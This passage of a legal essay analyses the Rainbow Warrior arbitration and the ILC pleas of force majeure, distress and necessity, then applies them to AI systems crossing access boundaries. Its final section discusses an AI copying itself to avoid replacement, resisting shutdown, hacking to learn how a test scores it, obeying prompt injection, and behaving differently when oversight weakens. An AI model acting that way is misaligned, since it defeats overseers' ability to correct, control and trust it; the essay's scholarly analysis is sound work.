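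Keith's argument is stronger. The majority explained why an examination was hard to arrange over one weekend, but not why France had to finish everything that weekend. Keith admitted that the disagreement had limited practical consequences, since France was in breach from February in any case and New Zealand would very probably have consented to a properly supported request.

### Prieur: a decision already made

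The arbitrators accepted that Prieur's wish to see her dying father was a humanitarian reason that deserved both governments' consideration, but found that France had not asked for New Zealand's consent in good faith. The French foreign ministry's telegram of 5 May to its embassy in Wellington described the decision to bring her home as final. The tribunal also thought it very unlikely that France had organized a special flight from Hao within an hour of announcing her departure. It concluded that France had decided that morning to bring her home that day, with or without New Zealand's approval. France gained only 24 to 36 hours by not waiting for Brenner.

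New Zealand suspected an electoral motive because the French prime minister was a candidate in the upcoming presidential election. In 1989 the former prime minister told an interviewer that he had brought Prieur back because his government was in its last days. The tribunal declined to examine France's motives and relied only on France's failure to seek consent.

The arbitrators held unanimously that France had committed three material breaches concerning Prieur. It had not tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent on 5 May 1988, it had removed her from Hao on 5 and 6 May, and it had failed to send her back. The failure to return her was also a continuing breach. France said she was entitled to accumulated leave and then to maternity leave, but a state cannot rely on its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty. No medical report showed that her pregnancy needed special care, and New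 Zealand had given evidence that the hospital facilities in Papeete were good.

### When the three years ended

In its award of 30 April 1990, the tribunal held by two votes to one that France's obligation to keep the officers on Hao had ended on 22 July 1989, three years after New Zealand handed them over. The majority reasoned that because France had been in continuous breach, the obligation must also have run continuously, so the time the officers spent in Paris counted towards the three years.

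Keith disagreed. The Secretary-General had written "a period of three years", and the governments changed this to "not less than three years" in their agreement. He read the new wording as requiring three years on the island, whether in one stay or several. The stay replaced most of a long prison sentence, and on the majority's reading France could wait for the three years to run out during diplomacy and arbitration. France objected that the officers would then face restrictions on their contacts for much longer than three years. Keith answered that those restrictions applied only on Hao.

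The majority's argument about continuous breach shows that the obligation was in force while France was breaching it, but not when the obligation ended. That date determines which party loses out in a genuine emergency. If the three years ran by the calendar, Mafart's two months of excused absence shortened his stay. On Keith's reading, he would have had to make up those months later.

New Zealand asked the tribunal to order the officers' return. The tribunal refused because a court can order a state to end a wrongful situation only while the obligation is still in force, and the majority held that France's obligation had expired. Keith accepted that the refusal followed from the majority's expiry date.

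New Zealand had not asked for money. It argued that if a state could pay instead of performing, it could buy the privilege of breaking a treaty. The tribunal found unanimously that France had caused moral, political and legal damage by its affront to New Zealand's dignity and to its judicial and executive authorities. It believed it could award compensation for such damage but declined, partly because neither side had argued the point. Instead, it declared that its public condemnation of France was appropriate satisfaction. It also recommended, but did not order, that the two governments set up a fund to promote friendship between their citizens, with an initial French contribution of 2 million dollars.

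### Who was in distress?

The plea of distress depends on who the author of the act was, but the tribunal never identified that person. Mafart, a French officer, was the person in danger, but he was a patient and others put him on the aircraft. Maurel was with him and judged how serious his condition was, but only made a proposal. The decision lay with ministers in Paris, who were in no danger.

The tribunal avoided the problem by asking about humanitarian considerations "affecting the acting organs of the State", a phrase that does not distinguish between the person who acts and the person in danger. The phrase is hard to reconcile with the International Law Commission's later view that the agent, not the state, must be in distress. The Commission also quoted it as if it described France's own plea, but in the award the words are the tribunal's.

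Still, there is a good reason not to require the act's author to be on the spot. If Maurel had put Mafart on the aircraft without asking anyone, France could have argued that a doctor had acted to save his patient. It would be odd for France to lose this plea because Maurel followed the chain of command and asked first. A minister who approves what a doctor at the bedside recommends can reasonably rely on the doctor's position. In Prieur's case, by contrast, ministers in Paris decided on the sudden departure themselves, and no doctor on Hao had asked for it.

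It is easier to show that Mafart was in France's care. France had sent him to a remote island that he could not leave by himself, and only France could take him to a hospital. His position resembled that of a prisoner in the care of a prison officer. Prieur was in France's care for the same reason, but this did not help France because the dying person was her father, who was already in a Paris hospital, and her journey could not save him.

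### Where the conditions came from

The tribunal presented its three conditions as the result of its earlier legal discussion, but draft article 32 did not require a state to seek the other state's consent. The tribunal's wording suggests that this duty came from the 1986 agreement, since France had to seek consent "in terms of" that agreement. The two governments had already agreed on how to deal with emergencies, and an emergency did not excuse France from following that procedure.

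This condition also follows from the plea itself. Draft article 32 required that the author of the act had "no other means" of saving life. If New Zealand would have consented to a medical evacuation within a few hours, and Mafart could safely have waited that long, France had another means. The condition should not apply to every case of distress, because a pilot whose engine is on fire does not have to negotiate before she lands. The International Law Commission did not include it in article 24, but wrote in its commentary that an agent in distress must still meet other requirements, such as notifying the authorities of an arrival.

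The duty to restore the situation on Hao is less surprising, because an excuse that rests on an emergency should end with it. The condition of urgency is more doubtful. It covered medical considerations and "other considerations of an elementary nature", which go well beyond danger to life or health. The tribunal even wrote that the health of Prieur's father could have counted as acute urgency if France had informed New Zealand fully. Distress exists to save people from danger, so compassion is a poor basis for it, even though it is a good reason for a government to consent.

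The requirement that New Zealand recognize the emergency afterwards is also odd, because whether an act is lawful should not depend on how the injured state later reacts. The alternative requirement, clear proof of the emergency, avoids this problem, and the majority would have done better to rely on it. The majority would then have had to decide how ill Mafart was on 13 December instead of drawing conclusions from New Zealand's diplomatic notes.

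### Would the plea for Mafart succeed under the 2001 text?

Article 24 now requires a threat to life, and the International Law Commission wrote that the danger to Mafart was "perhaps not life-threatening". It added that the danger was real and might have been imminent, and that Croxson had not denied it. France could rely on these points and on the majority's reference to a "serious risk to life" when it described the ground for the evacuation. France could also ask a tribunal to judge the risk by what Maurel knew at the time, when Mafart was in severe pain that nobody could explain.

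France would then have to explain why it flew Mafart to Paris. Croxson and Mallinson believed Tahiti had a surgical centre, and wrote that the long flight to Paris would have been dangerous if he had really had an impending obstruction. New Zealand put Papeete at little more than an hour's flight from Hao. A more serious condition would have made it less reasonable to fly him past the nearest surgeon. If he was well enough to spend 20 hours on an aircraft, his life was probably not at stake.

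France had told New Zealand that neither Hao nor Papeete had the specialized facilities Mafart needed. They may have lacked the facilities for his tests, but article 24 allows a breach only to save life, and the tests were meant to find the cause of a recurrent illness. A tribunal that applied the 2001 text would therefore probably reject the plea of distress for Mafart's removal. Necessity would hardly help, since one officer's medical tests are not an essential interest of the state. France would have had to keep Mafart on Hao a little longer, let a New Zealand doctor examine him there, and ask for consent again.

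## What changes with the choice of plea

France called Major Mafart's evacuation force majeure, but the Rainbow Warrior tribunal judged it as distress. This helped France, which no longer had to show that keeping him on Hao was impossible. Each plea has its own conditions, however, so a state that escapes one difficulty by changing its plea may meet another. Under the 2001 text, the main differences are these:

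| | Force majeure (article 23) | Distress (article 24) | Necessity (article 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternatives open to the state** | None, because performance is materially impossible | No other reasonable way to save life | The breach is the only way to protect the interest |
| **The state's own part in the emergency** | The plea fails if the emergency is due to the state's conduct | The plea fails if the emergency is due to the state's conduct | The plea fails if the state contributed to the emergency |
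| **Harm to others** | No weighing | The act must not be likely to create a comparable or greater peril | The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community |
| **Special exclusions** | The state assumed the risk | None | The obligation itself rules out necessity |

### Alternatives open to the state

In distress and necessity, a tribunal must decide whether the state should have chosen differently.

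The International Law Commission wrote that a plea of necessity fails if the state had other lawful means available, even if they were more expensive or less convenient. The state must also do no more than is strictly necessary. For example, if one flight with rocks and sandbags closes the gap in the Sudland embankment, the state cannot plead necessity for a second flight.

Distress leaves more room for judgement. Candioti, the drafting committee's chairman, explained that "no other reasonable way" gives the agent some choice, although tribunals should read the phrase narrowly. According to the International Law Commission's record, he added that any comparison of alternatives must consider that the agent was trying to save lives.

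Suppose the Norland pilot with ice on her wings could also try to land on a frozen lake in Norland. Her chance of crashing is one in five there and one in a hundred at the Sudland airfield. Distress should still cover the landing in Sudland, because the lake is a possible way to save her crew but hardly a reasonable one when it is twenty times as dangerous. Distress should not cover the Sudland landing if she could land just as safely on a Norland motorway, even if doing so would wreck the aircraft. Article 24 protects lives, so Norland could not break its obligation merely to save an aircraft.

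### When the state helped to cause the emergency

The Commission's earlier draft barred force majeure whenever the state had "contributed" to the impossibility. Crawford thought this too broad. He told the Commission in June 1999 that states often contribute to such situations as part of a chain of events, and may do so without acting unlawfully (the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999)). Articles 23 and 24 therefore bar the plea only if the emergency is "due to" the state's conduct, alone or in combination with other factors.

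The International Law Commission explained that a state loses its plea only if it played a substantial role in causing the event. A state keeps its plea if it acted in good faith and did something that looks like a mistake only in hindsight, provided that its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. Even lawful conduct can defeat the plea. The drafting committee deleted the word "wrongful" from this exclusion because it caused confusion.

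In *Libyan Arab Foreign Investment Company v. Burundi* (1991), the Libyan company held shares in a holding company set up to invest in Burundi's economy. It complained that Burundi had expelled the holding company's Libyan managers and barred the Libyan company from any activity in the country. According to the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), Burundi replied that it was objectively impossible for the company to keep taking part in the management. This may have been true, since the managers could hardly run the business from abroad, but Burundi's own decision had clearly kept them out.

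The arbitrators did not need a separate rule about self-caused emergencies to reject the plea, because an impossibility that a government creates by decree does not meet the definition of force majeure. That rule matters more when a state's conduct combines with an outside event. For example, Norland's engineers might keep a reservoir unusually full during a dry spring, and a record storm might soon afterwards make it overflow and destroy a road that Norland has promised to keep open for Sudland. Norland can still plead force majeure if filling the reservoir was sensible on the forecasts its engineers had, but it should lose the plea if they knew that the spillway was blocked.

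Article 25 is stricter than the rule on force majeure because it bars necessity if the state "contributed" to the situation. Candioti justified the difference by saying that force majeure occurs less often than necessity and that necessity should remain narrow. The drafting committee deleted "materially" before "contributing" but still wanted the commentary to explain that the contribution must be serious and substantial.

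The commentary therefore uses "substantial" for all three pleas, which makes the difference smaller than the articles suggest, but the difference could still decide a case. If the full reservoir made the flood a third higher, Norland contributed substantially to a disaster that was mainly due to the storm. A tribunal could reject necessity because of that contribution and still regard the flood as force majeure.

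### Harm to others

Harm to others does not affect a plea of force majeure, but it can defeat a plea of distress. The International Law Commission gave two examples in which distress would fail. A military aircraft carrying explosives might cause a disaster by making an emergency landing, and a nuclear submarine with a serious breakdown might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

The submarine's captain can plead distress because her crew is in her care, but this does not let her put their lives above those of strangers in the port. If a hundred sailors can survive only by exposing a city to radiation, article 24 does not excuse the submarine's entry.

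Under article 24, a tribunal compares one peril with another, and the Commission wrote that it must do so in light of the purpose of saving lives. Damage to property should therefore rarely defeat the plea. A pilot may land in a vineyard to save four people, even if she ruins the harvest. But the Commission also wrote in its commentary that the protected interests must "clearly outweigh" the other interests at stake, which could include those of the vineyard's owner. Four lives would easily meet that test, but a tribunal might hesitate if the damage were enormous.

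Necessity protects a wider range of the affected state's interests than distress does. For example, a sinking Norland patrol boat might be able to save its crew only by entering a bay in Sudland, where its leaking fuel would destroy the fishery on which the whole coast depends. Norland would have a good case for distress, because the fuel creates no comparable danger to life. If Norland had to plead necessity instead, Sudland could answer that the entry seriously impaired one of its essential interests.

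### Assumed risks and obligations that rule out a plea

A state cannot plead force majeure if it has accepted the risk of the event. In the International Law Commission's debate, Crawford gave the example of a state that guarantees another state against flooding caused by climatic factors. The guarantor cannot later plead force majeure because of exceptional monsoon rains. It might still be able to do so if a dam collapsed, because the guarantee did not cover floods of that kind.

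A state that accepts a risk loses the plea of force majeure only if it accepts the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. If Norland has promised its own farmers compensation for floods, that promise does not stop it from pleading force majeure against Sudland. Similarly, Crawford thought that a state that lets foreign troops onto its territory does not normally accept the risk that they will coerce it.

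Under an exclusion specific to necessity, a state cannot rely on that plea if the rule it broke rules it out. The International Law Commission pointed out that some conventions on armed conflict expressly exclude military necessity as an excuse. Others include a limited exception in the rule itself. The Hague Regulations on land warfare, for instance, forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. If a commander burns a village without meeting that condition, his government cannot use article 25 as a second, more lenient test.

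Article 24 has no corresponding exclusion, but a treaty could still exclude distress if its wording were clear enough.

### What the state still owes

An agent in distress may still have to report details of the voyage, passengers and cargo on arrival. The International Law Commission cited a 1935 Canadian case, *Cashin and Lewis v. The King*, in which a ship that entered a port in distress had to report on its voyage.

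Crawford also proposed an article requiring a state that relied on any circumstance precluding wrongfulness to inform the other state. He accepted that a state could not always give notice beforehand, because an emergency excuses the state from the moment it arises. The drafting committee postponed the proposal until the Commission had considered how states should settle disputes, and the 2001 chapter on these circumstances contains no such article.

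Under article 27, the state must resume performing its obligation once the emergency ends. The two states may still have to settle practical details, such as when a repaired ship leaves and whether a tug goes with it.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state whose plea succeeds must pay for material loss caused by its act. Such a payment would differ from reparation because the state has committed no wrong. It would also cover less, because the article does not provide for moral damage. In the Rainbow Warrior dispute, New Zealand's main injury was moral damage to its dignity and legal authority.

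Crawford argued strongly for compensation in cases of distress and necessity. If a ship in distress pollutes a harbour, he said, the port state should not have to bear the loss, and it might be less willing to help the next ship if it did. He thought the argument even stronger for necessity, where a state acts to protect its own interests or other interests that concern it. In the Danube case, Hungary acknowledged that necessity would not release it from compensating its partner.

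Crawford proposed compensation for distress and necessity but not for force majeure. The drafting committee found it difficult to confine the rule to those two pleas and removed the restriction, so article 27 applies to all three. The article does not specify when a state must pay or how much. The Commission left this for the states concerned to agree, which leaves the injured state in a weak position if the other government refuses. A tribunal could reasonably follow Crawford's distinction, because a state has a stronger duty to pay if it chose to save its own people by harming a neighbour than if a storm blew its aircraft across the border.

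### A hospital ship in a closed harbour

A Norland navy hospital ship has 40 patients on ventilators. Its generators have failed and its batteries will last three hours, but the diesel engines that drive the propellers still work. The nearest Norland port is ten hours away. A Sudland harbour is two hours away, but a treaty closes it to Norland's state vessels. Nobody answers the captain's radio calls, and no other ship or helicopter can arrive in time. All 40 patients will die if the power runs out, so the captain takes the ship into the Sudland harbour.

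Norland cannot plead force majeure because the captain could have stayed outside. It has a strong case for distress because the patients are in the captain's care, she has no other reasonable way to save them, and her arrival endangers nobody. She must report to the harbour authorities and leave once the ship has safe and reliable power. If she damages a quay on the way in and repairs cost 200,000 dollars, Sudland can ask Norland to pay for them, but Norland does not owe Sudland an apology.

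Necessity would be harder to establish. Norland would have to persuade a tribunal that the lives of 40 patients are an essential interest under article 25, and Sudland could challenge Norland's part in the breakdown under a stricter test. Suppose the navy had postponed an overhaul of the generators by a month, and contaminated fuel from a reputable supplier then stopped them. A tribunal might find that the delay contributed substantially to the emergency but that the emergency was mainly due to the fuel. Norland would then lose its plea of necessity but keep its plea of distress.

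Suppose the ship also carries ammunition, which an earlier leak has made unstable. The ammunition has a 5 per cent chance of catching fire in the harbour, which would kill 3,000 people in the town. At sea, a fire would endanger only the people on board.

The test under article 24 is whether the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, and a peril is a danger of harm, not the harm itself. The ship creates that danger as soon as it brings the ammunition into the town. Norland might argue that a 5 per cent chance does not make a disaster "likely", but article 24 requires only that the peril be likely. The International Law Commission's submarine example supports this reading, because the Commission said only that the submarine "might" contaminate the port.

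Staying outside results in 40 deaths. Entering prevents them but adds an expected 150 deaths in the town, which is 5 per cent of 3,000. By this measure the peril to the town is greater, so the plea of distress fails.

The articles do not require this or any other expected-value calculation. With a 1 per cent chance of fire, the expected loss would be 30 lives, fewer than the 40 patients, but a tribunal could still call the two perils comparable and reject the plea. It might also give extra weight to the risk of a catastrophe, or to the fact that the townspeople had no say.

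A tribunal has to consider the probability of harm as well as the number of people at risk, although the Commission did not say how. The commentary excludes conduct that "endangers more lives than it may save". Taken literally, this would rule out entry even if the chance of fire were one in 10,000, because 3,000 people would still be in some danger. It would also rule out many emergency landings at airports near cities.

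The ammunition would probably defeat a plea of necessity too. Norland could argue that the visit impaired no interest if no fire broke out, but no reasonable assessment of the competing interests would justify exposing 3,000 people to such a risk for the sake of 40. Force majeure would not depend on the cargo. If the engines had also failed and the current had carried the ship into the harbour, Norland could still plead force majeure, provided that its own conduct had not caused the failure.

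The duty to give information could save the patients. If the captain can reach the harbour authorities and tells them about the ammunition, they may send the ship to an empty pier far from the town. With only 20 people close enough to be killed, the expected loss from a 5 per cent chance of fire falls to one life. If Sudland agrees, Norland has its consent and needs no plea.

### Does distress need its own article?

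One objection to article 24 is that distress is just necessity applied to persons. The agent breaks an obligation in order to prevent something worse, and the law excuses this because human life matters more than respect for a border. The Commission could have written a single rule for every case in which a state chooses the lesser evil. France went further and suggested combining all the circumstances precluding wrongfulness in one article, though it acknowledged important distinctions between them.

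Crawford also answered the argument that the law of the sea and similar rules already cover distress. According to the International Law Commission, he replied that such rules may give a captain a defence or prevent the port state from exercising jurisdiction over the ship, but do not determine whether the captain's own state is responsible for what she did. This shows that the law of responsibility must deal with cases of distress, but it does not explain why the plea of necessity could not cover them.

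The International Law Commission answered that necessity involves a choice between international law and other legitimate interests of the state, while distress involves the immediate interest in saving lives.

The British government asked whether distress should cover police officers who cross a boundary to rescue someone from a mob. Crawford thought this case belonged under necessity because the officers had no particular responsibility for the victim. But they, like a captain with passengers, are trying to save a life immediately. The difference is their relationship to the person in danger, which the Commission's answer does not mention.

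Scholars and governments have also asked whether these pleas make conduct lawful or merely excuse it. Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, argued for keeping the two ideas apart in a 1999 article subtitled "A Plea for Excuses". The articles on state responsibility do not clearly divide the pleas into distress as an excuse for an agent under unbearable pressure and necessity as a justification for a sensible choice. Crawford regarded all three pleas as closer to excuses, and article 24, on distress, requires a comparison of perils, which is typical of a justification.

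The objection is therefore right that distress and necessity have much in common, but merging them would make the plea harder for a captain's state to establish. The state would have to show that one passenger's life was an essential interest and that no other lawful option existed, not even a dangerous one. It would also lose the plea more easily if it had contributed to the emergency. The Commission could have avoided these results by adding exceptions for agents with lives in their care, but those exceptions would in substance have reproduced article 24.

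### What the agent believed and what was true

Suppose the hospital ship carries no ammunition, and engineers in Sudland discover a faulty battery gauge. The batteries would have lasted twelve hours, long enough to reach the Norland port. The captain had no reason to doubt the gauge, but her patients were never in danger.

This false alarm would not have defeated Norland's plea under the wording Crawford proposed. But on a strict reading of the adopted text, Norland would be responsible for the entry.

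The strict reading has some merit, because governments can easily claim that an agent was afraid, and a neighbour should not have to bear the loss from another state's faulty equipment. But a captain cannot act on facts that nobody on board could have discovered, so a rule that depends on them gives her no guidance when she has to decide. It might also encourage her to wait until the ventilators stop.

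The commentary on necessity is more realistic than the one on distress, which is surprising because necessity is the stricter plea. It uses the standard of the evidence reasonably available at the time, and a tribunal could also apply that standard to distress. The captain would then have to make any checks that time allowed. Article 27 would address the concern about cost, because Sudland could still ask Norland to pay for the damaged quay.

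Belief should count for less in force majeure. A captain who wrongly thinks her rudder has jammed can still steer away from the harbour, so her belief does not make compliance materially impossible.

In the hardest version, the ship is again carrying ammunition, but the navy has listed it as medical supplies. The captain reasonably believes that her ship endangers nobody, while officials in Norland know the truth. The articles do not specify whose knowledge counts when a tribunal decides whether her entry was likely to create a greater peril. If only the captain's knowledge counted, Norland could keep its plea by hiding dangerous cargo from its own captains. The claim is against Norland, so a tribunal should take into account what its officials knew and reject the plea, even though the captain did nothing wrong.

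## Which plea would fit an AI that crosses a boundary to protect its users or the public

Articles 23, 24 and 25 bind states, so a company whose software breaks into someone else's network cannot plead distress under them. The three pleas can still serve as an analogy, because people ask similar questions about AI systems: could the system have done otherwise, whose life was at stake, and what interest did it protect? The analogy does not require AI systems to be legal persons. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that a system that takes consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. Someone else, usually the system's developer or operator, then has to answer for a violation.

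The articles apply directly if a state uses the system. Suppose Norland's coastguard launches an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI system, and it enters Sudland. The system is not a person, so it is not an agent in the law of state responsibility, but the coastguard is an organ of Norland and acts through the system. Norland should therefore have to answer for the flight as if an officer had flown the aircraft, and it can raise the same pleas. Distress would be the hardest to establish, because article 24 concerns the person who acted for the state, and the officers who launched the aircraft are safe in an office. If the aircraft carried passengers, Norland would have to argue that they were in those officers' care.

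For private systems, the counterpart of a border is a boundary, which is a limit on access, disclosure or action set by someone entitled to set it. Examples are a password on a hospital's records, a user's instruction to keep a diagnosis secret, and a developer's rule that a system may read files but not delete them. A thief who encrypts stolen files does not set a boundary, because he has no right to keep the owner out.

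### Five ways to cross a boundary

The closest parallel to the storm-driven aircraft is an AI system that has lost control of its own actions. Suppose a hijacker seizes the server that runs a travel company's booking assistant and uses the assistant's passwords to copy a hotel chain's customer records. Force majeure fits because the assistant's software never selected that action. A fault can have the same effect, as when a failing memory chip makes the assistant write to the wrong company's database. National criminal law makes a similar distinction. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, 2025) quotes the American Model Penal Code, which requires a voluntary act and does not count a reflex or a convulsion as one.

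Force majeure is less convincing if the hijacker only supplies text. AI systems often read web pages and emails, where an attacker can hide a command (prompt injection). If the booking assistant reads such a command and sends the guest list to a stranger, it has processed the text normally and could have ignored the command. The assistant is more like a captain obeying a forged order than a ship adrift. The developer would also struggle to call the attack unforeseen, since security researchers have warned about prompt injection for years.

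Distress is the plea that fits an autopilot that saves its passengers. Suppose the pilot of a small aircraft faints, and an autopilot built for this emergency lands on a closed military airfield because no other runway is within range. The autopilot could have stayed away from the airfield, but the three passengers would probably have died. They depend on it completely, since nobody else on board can fly and the manufacturer designed it to land them safely. The conditions of article 24 also apply, so the plea would fail if a civilian runway were just as close, or if the autopilot's cameras showed a crowded bus crossing the military one.

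Distress also seems to fit a health assistant that calls an ambulance against instructions. Suppose a woman has told the assistant on her phone never to share her data. One night she describes crushing chest pain and then stops answering, so the assistant sends her location and symptoms to the ambulance service. Here, unlike at a border, the person who set the boundary is the one whom crossing it may save. A plea is therefore needed only if her instruction was meant to cover this case. She was probably thinking of advertisers and insurers, and doctors make a similar assumption about a patient's wishes when they treat someone unconscious who has not refused treatment. If she had told the assistant not to call an ambulance even if she was dying, a plea of distress would override the wishes of the person it was meant to protect.

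In the next case, a security company uses an AI system to inspect network traffic on behalf of clients. The system finds that intruders have reprogrammed the pumps at a waterworks whose owner is not a client, and that poisoned water will reach a city in forty minutes. It enters the waterworks' network with a password it found in the traffic and stops the pumps. The plea would have to be necessity, because the city's residents are not in the system's care.

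Safe drinking water for a city is clearly an essential interest, but the breach must also be the only way to protect it. The system can call the waterworks' engineers without breaching any boundary, and they may already be repairing the damage. The system has little information about the plant, and stopping the pumps could cut off water to hospitals and fire hydrants. The plea becomes plausible only if nobody who can act is reachable in time and the system has good evidence that stopping the pumps is safe.

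A system might also cross a boundary to preserve itself, for example by copying itself to an outside server when it learns that its developer will replace it next week. A literal translation of Article 24, which lets a pilot save her own life, would seem to cover the copying, but nobody has established that running software is alive in the relevant sense. The developer is also entitled to switch the system off, so the decision to replace it is a boundary rather than a peril. O'Keefe leaves open whether AI systems could have interests that the law ought to protect. Even if they do, the system would have to show that copying itself was the only way to protect those interests, when the developer could keep the old version in storage. A system that resists shutdown because it controls a patient's ventilator has a much better case, because it is protecting the patient's life.

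None of the three pleas would cover an AI that broke into another company's network only to learn how a test scores its performance, because it would have a choice and would not be protecting anyone.

### When is a user "entrusted" to a system?

Whether distress or necessity fits depends on whether the people in danger are in the system's care. A hospital's bedside monitor is an easy case, because the hospital has assigned it to watch a particular patient and the nurses rely on its alarm when they leave the room. If nobody on the ward responds and the monitor therefore sends the patient's readings to a doctor who lacks permission to see them, its operator can argue that the patient was entrusted to the monitor.

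Suppose instead that a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a database and mentions that he has just swallowed a bottle of pills. The assistant should urge him to get help and tell him how, but neither he nor anyone else has relied on it to keep him alive, so he is closer to a stranger in the water than to a passenger. If the assistant searched his employer's confidential files for his home address, the operator could not easily plead distress.

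Care can still begin during a conversation, as it can when a ship takes people aboard. If the assistant tells the programmer to stay on the line and promises to call an ambulance, he might not call one himself. The operator then has a stronger duty to make sure help arrives, because its system has discouraged him from looking for help elsewhere.

Some legal scholars would give AI systems duties towards all their users. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the usual tests for fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act loyally in another person's interest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that computer scientists have neglected this duty of loyalty and should build it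 into their methods for shaping a system's behaviour.

Loyalty is not enough to establish the special relationship that distress requires. An accountant owes her client loyalty, but his life is not in her care. If every user of a chatbot counted as entrusted to it, the developer could plead distress on behalf of millions of people, as Norland's health minister wanted to do for the whole population. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some lawyers take fiduciary duties to include an obligation to obey the law. On that view, loyalty would not give a system a general licence to break rules for its users.

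### A special relationship without fear

Distress requires a special relationship, a rule that might rest on the agent's duty of care, the pressure on a person in mortal danger, the need for an immediate decision, and the risk of abuse. Of these reasons, pressure applies least to software. The Norland pilot deserves leniency partly because she is afraid to die. An autopilot may be destroyed with the aircraft, but there is no good evidence that it fears the crash, and a health assistant that runs in a distant data centre is not in danger.

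Courts may still need to decide what an AI system knew or intended. O'Keefe suggests that they could infer this from outward evidence, such as the information and instructions the system received and its written reasoning. Most of the workshop's participants favoured some version of this approach, which attributes to a system whatever mental states best explain its behaviour. A court could therefore find that the health assistant "knew" that the woman had stopped answering. This finding would help establish the facts of the emergency, but it would not be a reason to excuse the assistant out of sympathy.

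An AI system can also seldom argue that urgency left it no time to think, since it can compare a thousand options while a pilot is still reading her instruments. But it may lack time to reach a human with the authority to decide. The autopilot cannot wait for the air force to open the airfield, whereas the system that detected the poisoned water had forty minutes to telephone the waterworks.

The duty of care is the part of distress that applies best to an AI system, because people can assign a protective task to software as they do to a nurse. The risk of abuse also applies, and it is greater because a developer that lets its system cross boundaries decides for every conversation the system will ever have, whereas a captain decides about one ship. Without fear as an excuse, a plea of distress for an AI system would have to rest on good reasons for the act. The developer should then have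 to show that the breach did less harm than it prevented, even when the breach protected a user in the system's care.

### Who asked the system to protect the public?

Unlike a government, a company's AI system has only the tasks that its developer, operator and users give it. It is more like an international organization, which may plead necessity only for interests that it has the function of protecting. By that standard, the waterworks' own safety system could stop the pumps even if an engineer had forgotten to authorize it, because its function is to keep the water safe, but the security company's system could not, because its function is to inspect its clients' traffic.

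A developer could hardly supply the mandate by instructing its system to protect humanity, because the residents of the city did not choose the developer and the waterworks never agreed to let the system in. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that law, at least in democracies, has a better claim to guide AI than the rules companies write for their systems, because law comes from public and accountable institutions. A legislature could, for example, authorize certain security systems to stop the pumps at any waterworks under attack, and specify what evidence they need and who must pay for mistakes.

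Some of the workshop's participants considered giving AI systems fiduciary duties to a wider group, possibly including the general public, and having them balance those duties. This would describe the water case more realistically than a rule of obedience to one user. But the system would then have to decide how much a stranger's safety counts against the waterworks' right to control its own network, which is the decision that needs a mandate.

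### Ninety rescues and a thousand mistakes

Even a system with a clear mandate will sometimes see an emergency where there is none, and rare emergencies make this problem much worse. Suppose a health assistant handles 10 million sessions in a year, of which 100 involve a real emergency that justifies a breach. It detects 90 per cent of them. In the remaining sessions it raises a false alarm only 0.01 per cent of the time, or once in 10,000. These invented figures give the following result:

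| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real emergency** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **No emergency** | about 1,000 | about 9,998,900 | 9,999,900 |

The assistant therefore commits about 1,090 breaches, of which 90, or roughly one in twelve, are justified. Most are unjustified despite its low error rate because almost 10 million sessions could trigger a false alarm, while only 100 could justify a breach. For half of its breaches to be justified, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 111,000 sessions.

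Whether 1,000 mistakes are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If the assistant only sends an unneeded ambulance, a health service might accept eleven false calls for each real one, although those ambulances could then reach other patients late. If a system enters another firm's network and stops its pumps, 1,000 mistakes would be intolerable. The same numbers could therefore be a reason to allow a narrow counterpart to distress and a strong reason against allowing a counterpart to necessity.

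Asking first would greatly reduce mistaken breaches. The assistant could ask the woman whether she needs an ambulance and give her a minute to answer. If 950 of the 1,000 users who are not in danger reply that they are fine, and all 90 who are in danger ask for help or stay silent, the assistant makes only 50 mistaken breaches. The Rainbow Warrior tribunal required France to seek New Zealand's consent in good faith, and an assistant that can ask its user within seconds has even less excuse not to.

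One proposal in the workshop report would call an AI system's conduct unreasonable if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of work. This test compares the assistant fairly with nurses on a telephone line, who also make mistakes, but it does not show whether either should be allowed to breach a boundary. If nurses raised false alarms in 0.02 per cent of calls, the assistant would pass the test despite its 1,000 mistaken breaches.

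### Pretexts, paying users and developers at fault

The arithmetic covers only accidental false alarms, but people will also invent emergencies. A man looking for his former wife could tell the health assistant that she has overdosed and that he needs her address. Human operators hear such stories too, but an attacker can try thousands of versions on an AI system and share the one that works. The pretext may therefore come from an outsider who deceives both the system and its developer, not from the party that crosses the boundary.

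It may also be difficult to establish afterwards why a system acted. A state must prove its plea, and a developer would naturally point to the reasoning its system recorded before the breach. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that such a record may omit the steps that determined the action. It also describes a risk of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law during tests and behaves differently when oversight weakens. Developers would need independent evidence of an emergency, such as sensor readings or a recorded call, before anyone should accept the system's own account.

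Another objection is that the system may favour its users, because a company that earns money from the people its system protects has a reason to value their safety above that of others. If two driverless taxis are escaping a wildfire over a private bridge that can carry only one of them, a system that is loyal to its passengers will try to get there first, even if the other taxi carries more people. Article 24 would rule out the plea if the crossing was likely to create a comparable or greater peril for others. To apply that condition, however, the system must give equal weight to the safety of people who have paid its operator and people who haven't. The duty of loyalty that Desai and Riedl recommend would need a similar limit.

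Finally, the developer may have caused the emergency. Suppose the health company closed its night-time nurse service to save money and left the assistant with no permitted way to call for help. Like a state that caused its own emergency, the company should not be able to argue that breaching the woman's instructions was the only way to save her.

But while that is a reason to hold the company responsible, it doesn't justify letting the woman die. When Norland loses a plea because its mechanics neglected an aircraft, it owes reparation, but that doesn't mean the pilot should have crashed. Similarly, a developer could design its assistant to call the ambulance and still have to pay for the harm its poor planning caused.

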